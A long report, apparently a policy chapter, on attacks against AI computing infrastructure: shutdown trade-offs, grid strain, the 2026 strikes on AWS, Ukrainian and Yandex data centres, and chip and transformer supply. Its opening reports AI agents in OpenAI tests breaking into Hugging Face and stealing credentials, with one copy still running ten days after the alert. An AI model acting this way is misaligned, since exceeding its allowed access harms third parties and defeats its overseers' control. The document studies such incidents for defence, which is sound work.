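The shutdown came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents were taking part on 11 July. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR does not know, and activity fell sharply late on 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came almost six days after that drop.

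Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. The attack spread through its systems over a weekend, and staff detected it that week with the help of AI, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to handle the attack data, so they ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Defenders of AI compute have another reason to keep such a model ready, because an attack might disable the data centres that run commercial models.

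Hugging Face's public disclosure also helped OpenAI work out what had happened. Four days later, OpenAI's investigators found stolen login credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The disclosure was modestly useful as a warning, because it helped to identify the source of an attack but did not prevent the next one.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. It says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is its own estimate, made with hindsight. A 30-minute limit would have been short enough for an intrusion that lasted three days, but in the steady attack on 100 halls, defenders would lose 60 in that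 time.

A hostile state will not shut down its own machines because defenders ask it to. If it runs the attack from rented or hijacked computers, defenders have to trace them and persuade each owner or cloud company to act. Shutting down the attacking computers also does not remove anything the attacker has already planted. Hugging Face, for example, still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials.

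An AI system acting outside its instructions would be easier to stop if one willing operator controlled all the machines running its copies. The operator would still have to find every copy. OpenAI needed ten days after the alert to find the last copy still running in its own systems.

### What a shutdown costs and cannot save

Switching off machines does not protect them from missiles or drones, and it cannot undo corruption that the developer has already saved. If an intruder has been quietly degrading a model for three weeks, every checkpoint from those weeks may contain the damage. The developer then has to find an older, clean copy and repeat the work done since it was saved.

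In other cases, the work done since the last checkpoint is a small part of the loss. If a training run uses 100,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every hour, a shutdown at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 accelerator-hours. Keeping the cluster off for a day loses another 2.4 million accelerator-hours, almost 50 times as much. The outage would probably last longer if staff have to check every machine, or if the sudden stop damages power equipment that takes months to replace. For a cluster that serves users, the main loss is the service, which hospitals, banks or government agencies may depend on.

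Whether to shut down on an uncertain alarm depends on how long the damage would last. Suppose that disabled halls take ten days to restore, as Maersk's network did, and that a precautionary shutdown costs every healthy hall one day. For the steady attack on 100 halls:

- With no response, all 100 halls are out for ten days, a loss of 1,000 hall-days.
- With a shutdown after 15 minutes, 30 halls are out for ten days and 70 for one day, a loss of 370 hall-days.
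- If the alarm turns out to be false, the shutdown wastes 100 hall-days.

The shutdown saves 630 hall-days if the attack is real and wastes 100 if it is not. On average, it is worth doing if the chance of a real attack is more than about one in seven. Managers who want to be nearly certain before they act will usually wait too long. But an attacker could exploit a policy of shutting down on weak evidence by staging false alarms, each of which would waste a day of work across the operator's whole fleet. After a few of these, staff might ignore the real one.

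Operators could reduce this disruption by cutting only the links between halls at the first credible alarm, then switching machines off if the evidence got stronger. Cutting the links would stop work that needs several halls but let work within a single hall continue. It would slow an attack that was still spreading, but not one that had already planted its code everywhere.

### The strain on the grid

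A large shutdown can also disrupt the electricity supply for everyone else. Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment, so if a large user suddenly stops drawing power, they briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Power Magazine points out that some generators may already be at their minimum output. The effect on the grid is the same whether the computers stop or switch to their own generators.

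When 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid in Virginia in 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Operators had to lower the voltage, but NERC found no serious danger. A bigger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a large part of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure on one line led data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to switch to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage caused more data centres to do the same, and total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4% of PJM's load. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that reliability standards allow.

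Grids can evidently cope with the sudden loss of a few gigawatts, at least under normal conditions. An emergency shutdown of every data centre in a region might be larger, and it might come during a wider attack, when the grid was already in trouble. Data centre operators could reduce the strain by isolating their computer networks immediately, warning the grid company, and powering the machines down over several minutes.

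American regulators are working on rules to keep data centres connected to the grid. A PJM official complained that the data centres had disconnected too readily during a fault that the grid's protective equipment had handled correctly. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such users by the end of the year, and PJM expects requirements for staying connected during brief disturbances to follow in 2027. The rules would not necessarily prevent a deliberate shutdown, but they could require an operator to plan one with the grid company.

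Switching everything back on at once is also risky, because demand can rise faster than power plants can respond. NERC recommends that agreements with large users limit how quickly those users reconnect. After a regional shutdown, data centres might therefore have to wait their turn for grid power even if their machines were clean and ready to run.

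## What the strikes on data centres in 2026 did

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres from the air in 2026. The three campaigns provide some of the first real evidence of how much computing a few strikes can disable and how long recovery takes. How much the owners could keep running depended mostly on their spare capacity in places the attackers did not hit, and disconnecting machines would not have saved the data centres that were attacked.

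### Two Amazon regions in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centres into regions, and each region into availability zones of one or more data centres. Customers can run the same service in several zones so that it survives the loss of one. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. The outages disrupted some banking operations, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

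In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole AWS region went offline. Accounts of the weapon differ. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another drone attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain data centre some months after the war began in February, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed". Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* attributes the disruption to the war without naming a weapon.

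On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Six and a half months after the first strikes, the Bahrain region was completely down and the UAE region was partly down. AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, about nine months after the region went offline.

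After the March strike, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions. Most moved in time because about a month passed before the second attack, in April. Iran eventually disabled the entire Bahrain region, but by then most of the work had moved elsewhere.

AWS evidently had enough free servers in other regions to take in these customers. An AI developer that suddenly lost several hundred thousand accelerators would have more trouble replacing them, because few companies keep that many idle. It would probably have to divert others from its own research or outbid other customers.

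AWS had also designed its services to survive the loss of one zone, but it said they could not withstand damage to several at once. Spreading a service across zones in one region protects it well against a fire or a failed transformer, but much less against an enemy that can reach the whole region.

Iran may not have needed high coverage. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Iran may have wanted to harm Gulf states, which have invested heavily to attract American technology companies. A few strikes on well-known companies could do that. The analysis also points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a large commercial data centre, or how much. Arnold made a similar objection to MAIM, that a state may be unable to tell which data centre is running the dangerous project.

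### Ukrainian hosting companies

From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Some websites went offline when their servers did.

One of the eight was MiroHost, which hosts websites and registers internet addresses. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Scientific American* that an attack on 23 September destroyed the company's data centre in Kyiv but affected only about one client in 20. MiroHost had already reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian machines. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says it had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack.

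The location of the reserve probably mattered as much as its size. All three countries belong to NATO, so Russia would have had to attack the alliance to reach the reserve. A second site in Kyiv would have cost about as much and left both buildings exposed to the same missiles.

The MiroHost account covers one company and comes from its president. Websites are much easier to duplicate than AI training, because a host can keep copies on ordinary servers in several countries. Still, the case shows that a small company can lose its main building and keep nearly all its clients online if it pays for a full reserve in advance.

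### Three of Yandex's six sites

Ukraine responded in October by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs search, email, taxi, delivery and payment services, and a cloud platform that many other Russian companies use. Drones hit its data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir.

Reports differ slightly on the dates because the strikes came at night. According to Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, they came on the nights before 8, 9 and 11 October, and Yandex announced the first two together on 9 October. Reports also differ on how many large sites Yandex had. Tom's Hardware gives five, but Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* lists six by name, so six is the better figure.

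Yandex's Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped completely, and Kaluga, the largest, lost several modules. Millions of people use Yandex every day, and many could not call a taxi, pay for things or read their email. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also reports problems with news websites, a St Petersburg airport's online services and glucose monitors for people with diabetes. Users in at least six other countries, including Kazakhstan, Armenia and Serbia, had trouble too.

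Yandex's recovery took place in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October | The Sasovo site stops |
| 9 October | Part of the Kaluga site stops |
| 11 October | The Vladimir site stops |
| 23 October | Yandex's main cloud services are working again |
| 29 October | The main functions of all Yandex services are working again |
| 10 November | Yandex says it has recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and cannot recover the rest |
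| 19 November | The cloud platform returns to its normal service guarantees |
| 2 December | Yandex says users can again reach 99.99% of the files on Disk, its file storage service |

The cloud dates come from Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), which cites a letter from Yandex to its customers. Vedomosti reported the wider recovery on 29 October in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) and gave the figure for Disk in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Most of this is Yandex's own account, and the company had good reason to reassure its customers.

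Experts estimated in October that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex declared its cloud platform back to normal after six weeks. Both claims could be right, because a company can move its services to other machines long before it replaces the broken ones. Yandex opened new availability zones in October and November and offered customers capacity in them.

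This also helps explain why Yandex appears to have recovered so much faster than AWS. Yandex measured whether its services worked, while AWS reported on particular sites, which most of their customers had already left. Yandex also still had working data centres in the same country, and much of its business depended on restoring service quickly. Part of the difference may be that AWS suffered worse damage.

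The 2.84% of data permanently lost could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, but customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since made backups the default for new virtual machines, according to Prime's *Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). An AI developer's equivalent of such a backup would be a recent checkpoint stored at a distant site.

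Yandex also let cloud customers use the platform for free throughout October and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. On 11 October it had changed its user agreement to disclaim responsibility for damage from drones and missiles, so its customers had to bear much of the cost of an attack.

### Losing one site, two or three

Yandex had prepared to lose one data centre by regularly switching off one of the six and moving its work to the others, according to a BBC News Russian report that Meduza cites. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud platform went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity, and called it a very bad sign. Meduza added that any further strike would make the crisis worse.

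Some arithmetic shows why three losses are so much harder to cope with than one. Suppose a company has six equal sites and wants to keep all its services running:

| Sites lost, out of six | Capacity left | Extra capacity the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 20% more than its normal load |
| Two | 67% | 50% more |
| Three | 50% | 100% more |

To survive losing half its sites, a company has to own twice the computing capacity it normally uses, which is roughly what MiroHost did. Yandex's position was more complicated because its sites differed in size and part of its Kaluga site kept working. Spare machines are also not enough if the data they need is in a building that has lost power.

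Few companies would pay for such a large reserve to guard against accidents. Ukraine took out two sites and part of a third in four days, but random accidents would rarely take down that many at once. If each of six sites fails for one week a year, at random and independently of the others, two or more will be down together for about two days a year, and three or more for little more than an hour. A company that considered only those odds might sensibly prepare to lose just one site.

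Warning did not help Yandex much either, because Kaluga came under attack a day after Sasovo, and Vladimir two days after that. AWS's customers in Bahrain, by contrast, had about a month to leave. An attacker who can strike several times in one week leaves a large operator little time to find new machines and copy its data.

A customer can reduce this risk by using more than one operator. During the crisis Yandex advised its customers to arrange reserve capacity with three competitors, including VK. But about five Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK itself came under attack in October, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Moving to another company in the same country protects a customer against one operator's failures but may not protect it in a war.

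### Were Yandex's supercomputers damaged?

The strikes' effect on Russian AI depends largely on three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Both sites stopped completely.

*Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), which Meduza republished on 15 October from the science news site T-invariant, draws on interviews with four specialists. All four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. They thought smoke could have ruined machines that the flames never reached. According to the article, cleaning might take months, replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of equipment shortages, and Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

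Yandex gave a very different account on 26 October, saying that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The supercomputers were not yet running again, but the company said it would train models on them once they were.

The evidence that the machines survived is a brief statement from their owner, Yandex, which would not want to publicise a Ukrainian success. The specialists were independent of Yandex, but they inferred the damage from the fires and the design of the buildings. It is well established that the drones hit the sites, that two of the sites stopped, and that the supercomputers had been inside them, but the condition of the machines remains unconfirmed.

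Even by its own account, Yandex, Russia's leading AI company, lost the use of its main training machines for at least two weeks. If the specialists were right, the loss could last for years. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the chips would be hard to replace. That argument is much weaker if the chips survived.

The three supercomputers are small by the standards of leading AI developers. Their combined peak speed is about 70 petaflops (70,000 trillion calculations a second), according to TechRadar. An H100 can reach about 67 trillion calculations a second at the same high precision, so the three together equal roughly 1,000 H100s. This conversion is approximate because AI work mostly uses lower precision, but Colossus 2 has roughly 1,400 times as much compute as the three combined.

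Yandex's claim to have moved the machines is more believable because they are small. A 12-metre container can hold about 100 H100-equivalents, so three machines of this kind might fill a few dozen containers at most, even with older and bulkier equipment. The owner of a damaged data centre can take out the accelerators and install them in another building. For a site with a million accelerators, that would be an enormous job, and the new building would need enough power and cooling.

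### Sberbank's unfinished data centre

Ukraine also struck a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in the week after the attacks on Yandex. The bank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, confirmed the attack but said all its systems and services were working normally, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026).

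The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the site was still under construction, in which case there may have been little service to interrupt. Sberbank was therefore not necessarily better prepared than Yandex. Vedyakhin's statement could be true even if the building was severely damaged, and it is almost no evidence of how well Sberbank could cope with losing a data centre it was using.

An attack on an unfinished site may still have a lasting effect. It destroys capacity the owner expected to have later, and in the strike model, preventing new compute from coming into use causes much longer delays than destroying existing compute once. But if the owner has not yet installed the accelerators, it can put them in another building.

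### How far this applies to leading AI developers

No attacker in 2026 tried to destroy the training clusters of a leading AI developer. The American cloud sites in the Gulf served many kinds of customers, the Ukrainian targets included ordinary hosting companies, and Yandex's supercomputers were old and small. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes on Russian data centres to have minimal effect on the global AI race, partly because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

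The campaigns were also much smaller than the ones that supporters and critics of MAIM discuss. Iran damaged four AWS sites in March and April, and Ukraine hit about five Russian data centres in October. The strike model assumes several dozen targets. At Ukraine's October pace, an attacker would need seven months to hit the 35 American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in June. Those sites held only about half of the country's compute. During those seven months, their owners would be moving work, adding air defences and installing new chips elsewhere.

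The targets in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf were also all within reach of weapons their enemies were already using in a war. The largest AI data centres are in the United States, so an attacker would have to reach that far and risk war with a nuclear power. A major military power could attack much faster than five sites a month, but no state has tried anything like this.

The strikes are better evidence of how a single site fails. They showed that a few drones can close a large data centre and that the owner may be unable to restore it for months, which supports the claim that individual sites are easy to disable. They are weaker evidence about leading developers, because nobody has yet had to repair or replace a huge AI cluster after an attack. Such a cluster might take longer to restore because it needs so much power and cooling, or less time because its owner has more money and better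 access to suppliers.

### Nets, bunkers and second sites

Owners have started to protect their data centres against attacks from the air. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, told Stokel-Walker that operators can put shields around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets or screens over a site. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn staff that a drone is coming. Stopping the drone is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission. Jamming also does not work on some newer drones, because they send no radio signals.

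Russia's Digital Development Ministry circulated recommendations in October that covered nets, jamming equipment, camouflage, underground construction and protection against shock waves. It sorted data centres into strategic, economic and corporate sites, which presumably need different levels of protection. Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, estimated that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5% to 10% to the cost of a site. He compared this with losing 87% of the site's value and months of work.

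On those figures, protection that always worked would pay for itself if the chance of a destructive strike during the site's life was above about 6% to 11%. If it stopped only half of such strikes, the chance would have to be twice as high. Protection may be a good investment near a war, but it looks less attractive for a company building in Iowa. The calculation leaves out the cost of downtime, and counting it would make protection more worthwhile.

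Building underground gives better protection but costs more. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, according to Tom's Hardware. Olshansky doubts that this is realistic for most companies, because a data centre would have to be very deep to be safe, and no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. He would rather have two copies of something than one very well protected copy.

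It is possible to compare the costs for AI data centres by applying these estimates to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a gigawatt of computing equipment:

| Defence | Extra cost per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections | About $2 billion to $4 billion | Chustuzian's 5% to 10% |
| Building underground | About $12 billion | Hall's claim that it doubles construction costs |
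| A complete second site | About $38 billion | Doubling capacity, as MiroHost did |

These comparisons are rough. Chustuzian was talking about Russian data centres in general, and Hall sells bunkers. A developer could also use a second site for experiments in peacetime and give them up in an emergency, so the reserve would really cost much less than $38 billion.

Russian companies are already looking for capacity abroad, some of them at data centres in Kazakhstan. TechRadar cites two industry sources who say a few have begun to move. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox says many cloud customers elsewhere could spread their work over several regions but do not, because this costs more and is technically complicated. The customers who lost data in Russia and the Gulf could often have kept a copy somewhere else.

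### The Emirati AI campus

The UAE had planned to put 5 gigawatts of data centres on one campus in Abu Dhabi, in one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. After the Iranian attacks, officials began revising the plan, and the project will now probably be a network of sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources.

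The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some added protection. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. They may build some sites underground and put the most sensitive government data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

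How much dispersal helps will depend on how small and numerous the sites are. The first phase alone would still put a fifth of the planned capacity at one site, comparable in power to the largest American sites. If the UAE divided the other 4 gigawatts among four sites, Iran would have five large targets. If the UAE divided them among 100-megawatt sites instead, there would be 41 targets in total, but the UAE would have to defend and connect them all.

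Keeping locations secret may not add much protection. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that supposedly showed where the first phase was being built. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was right, although the location had not been public. A hostile state may know about many sites that are missing from public databases.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to leave their large AI data centres exposed so that the threat of sabotage would remain believable. The UAE's reaction suggests that governments will instead disperse and fortify their data centres once they have seen real attacks. They have the same reasons to do so whatever the attacker's motive, although the strikes were not a direct test of MAIM because Iran was not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

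### Iran's threats and the reaction of investors

Iran has continued to threaten data centres. In late March its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target, including American technology companies and G42. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if the war resumed, Iran would attack sites important to the American economy. According to CNews' *Иран пригрозил ударами по американским дата-центрам*, he named AI data centres as possible targets and probably meant sites in allied countries in the Middle East. Later that month the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

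Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued so far, despite the threats and strikes and a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Analysts attribute some of the delays to worldwide equipment shortages and others to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Tahir Gok, a consultant who follows data centres in the region, considered it one of the strongest markets at the start of the year but now recommends waiting to see what happens.

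This somewhat supports the strike model's assumption that countries keep building after an attack, though the Gulf states are rich, and Iran has hit only a few of their data centres. There is also a sign of hesitation. OpenAI was expected to take about a fifth of the Emirati campus, but Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making good progress on the project.

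## How fast lost computing capacity can be replaced

Yandex could restore its services within weeks because it had working machines elsewhere. An owner without spare machines has to repair or replace what it lost, which can take hours or years:

| What the attack damages | Time to restore | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply, interrupted | 1 to 6 hours | Intrusion into the Ukrainian grid, 2015 |
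| Software, wiped | 10 days for the main network, about 2 months for the rest | Maersk, 2017 |
| Cooling | About 10 hours if the equipment can restart; at least 6 months if soot has reached the electronics | An outage near Chicago in 2025; experts' estimates for Yandex |
| Large transformers, destroyed | 2.5 to 4 years for a new order | American delivery times, 2025 and 2026 |
| Accelerators, destroyed | Weeks to years, depending on the buyer | World output in 2025; experts' estimates for Yandex |
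| Chip factory, destroyed | 2 to 4 years | TSMC's plants in Arizona |

These figures come from single cases and market surveys, so they give only a rough order. Repairs to different parts can happen at the same time, so a site returns to work when the slowest repair is finished.

The ten-hour figure for cooling comes from a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago, where a chiller failure in November 2025 stopped trading on CME, a large futures exchange. Replacing wrecked chillers would take much longer. Smoke is a separate danger at sites cooled with outside air. Carbon conducts electricity, so soot on a circuit board can cause short circuits, according to specialists in the article that Meduza republished. Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus* reports that experts expect that cleaning would take at least half a year. The largest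 AI clusters mostly use liquid cooling, which protects their components better.

### Transformers and buildings

A large data centre needs transformers to convert the high voltage of long-distance power lines into one its equipment can use. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the units that connect power plants to the grid took 144 weeks. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* dates that survey to the second quarter of 2025, and waits do not seem to have shortened since. In pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reports that an order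 can take more than three years.

Transformer manufacturers are short of copper and of the special steel that the cores require. They are building factories, but a new Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia will not open until 2028.

A company that has lost a transformer may be able to replace it sooner than these figures suggest by refurbishing an old unit, taking one from an unfinished project or paying another customer for its place in the queue. Some brokers told POWER that there is no real shortage and that buyers look in too few places. Brokers have an interest in saying this because they make their money finding such units, but they may well be right about a rich buyer who needs a few transformers urgently. If an attacker destroyed dozens, buyers would be competing with one another for these units.

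A data centre building takes roughly two years to construct, according to Global Data Center Hub, so an owner that lost everything and ordered replacements the next day would probably have a building before it had transformers. Using an existing building is much faster. xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre inside an empty factory in 122 days in 2024, and it used on-site gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Few companies have matched that speed, but a developer under attack could also use an existing building and temporary gas turbines.

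### The queue for chips and memory

The world's stock of AI compute, measured by chips sold, roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so chip makers must have delivered about 13 million that year. At that rate, replacing the 1.48 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the largest site, would take less than six weeks of world output. An owner who could buy all of that output would have replacement chips long before it had a place to install them.

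No owner can quickly replace lost computing capacity, because other customers have already bought the chipmakers' output. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with accelerators, is in the shortest supply. Samsung said in October 2026 that it had sold all its 2027 production of HBM4, the newest kind, and that the shortage would last into 2028, according to CNews. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, expects demand to exceed its capacity until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will open, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Customers tend to order more than they need during a shortage, so the true gap may be smaller.

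The processors are scarce as well. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, joked at a ceremony in December 2026 that he had no more wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) to share with customers.

A shortage hurts some buyers much more than others. Samsung has long-term agreements with ten large customers, and such agreements cover 60% to 70% of its capacity. Phonandroid's *Il n’y a déjà plus de RAM disponible pour 2027* adds that memory makers give cloud and AI companies priority over makers of phones and computers. If Microsoft or Google lost a data centre, it would still receive the chips it had ordered and could use them to replace the lost capacity. The growth formulas count only those planned deliveries, so the shortage doesn't lengthen the recovery times they give, but it makes a faster recovery unlikely.

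A government could move a favoured company up the queue for chips. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put orders for ventilators and vaccine supplies ahead of others. The act applies to companies in the United States, so it could influence what Nvidia sells and to whom, but could not compel a memory factory in South Korea. Priority would help one developer recover sooner and keep its project going, but other buyers would wait longer and the country's total computing capacity would not increase.

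### Replacing chips under sanctions

Experts thought Yandex would need one to three years to restore its three supercomputers if fire or explosions had damaged them, according to Jauns.lv. Losing the same capacity would be trivial for an American company. The three machines together have the computing power of roughly 1,000 H100s, which the world's chip makers delivered about every 40 minutes in 2025.

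The machines use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and Yandex bought them before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American sanctions have since stopped the import of such chips, and Russia makes no advanced chips of its own, according to UNN's *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation in the AI sector with Russia*. That leaves Russian companies with three ways to replace lost accelerators:

- **Smuggling.** A Russian supercomputer called MGU-270 contains Nvidia chips that came through Kazakhstan and China. An expert cited by Jauns.lv points out that its builders bought them before the worldwide shortage. A smuggler now has to find sellers who could easily sell to legal customers.
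- **Chinese chips.** A director at the Russian technology company T1 says Chinese makers will ship tens of thousands of cards within months, at about two thirds of Nvidia's price, according to Rambler. But another Russian executive says these chips are generally worse for training large models. The head of Sberbank also visited China in May 2026 to seek the best Chinese chips, and UNN, citing Reuters, reports that the talks produced nothing concrete.
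- **Renting abroad.** A decree that Vladimir Putin signed after the drone strikes lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious choice, because a financial group there has placed a large order for Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The United States could still make such sales conditional on keeping Russian customers out.

Yandex may not need any of these if, as it claims, its supercomputers survived. According to CNews, the three machines are independent, so they do not have to share a building. CNews also reports that the company told investors it had bought reserve capacity and equipment in advance and would not have to raise its investment budget. Spare chips are far more useful than cash to an owner under sanctions.

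China's ability to replace lost computing capacity falls between Russia's and America's. A Chinese developer that lost a cluster of Nvidia chips might replace them with a larger number of Huawei chips, but this would take considerably more electricity and a lot of engineering time.

### What the new chip factories have changed

All of this assumes that the chip factories keep working. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make them, according to Mint.

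TSMC has been building plants outside Taiwan, mainly in Arizona. By December 2026 they had reached these stages:

| Arizona plant | Process | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Workers are installing machines; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and smaller | Under construction; volume production due by the end of the decade |
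| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |

The dates for volume production are TSMC's own, as Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* reports. Smaller nanometre figures denote newer processes. The first plant can make Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators but not their successor, Rubin, which needs a 3-nanometre process. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, but AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* notes that the company has no timeline for spending the money. TSMC has also complained of shortages of water and labour, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026).

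Accelerators also need advanced packaging, in which a plant connects the processor to its memory. TSMC still does all of this in Asia, so chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan before data centres can use them. TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, and Intel also packages chips. Until these alternatives can handle large volumes, a blockade of Taiwan would stop much of Arizona's accelerator output too.

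Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that plants outside Taiwan could have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that the United States could have about 30% of the company's capacity for the most advanced processes by 2030. Losing every TSMC plant in Taiwan in 2028 would therefore still remove about 80% of the company's capacity. That is a little less than the loss of more than 90% of new compute in the strike model, but the difference would hardly change the delay for anyone who depended on TSMC.

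New plants elsewhere help a little. Samsung expects extra capacity from its factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2027, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. TSMC has one plant running in Japan and is building another there and one in Germany. Their timetables depend on demand, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. These plants were designed mainly for older processes than leading accelerators use.

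Rebuilding a destroyed chip factory would probably take more than two years. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took over three years from the start of construction to volume production. According to Hartware, TSMC has since cut the time to build a plant abroad to four or five quarters. This seems to cover construction alone, because the second Arizona plant needs about another year to install its machines and begin production.

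That estimate is for rebuilding one factory, with its engineers and suppliers still available. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it ships a few dozen a year. If several factories burned down at the same time, waiting for machines could add years to the rebuilding.

### German bearings and aircraft

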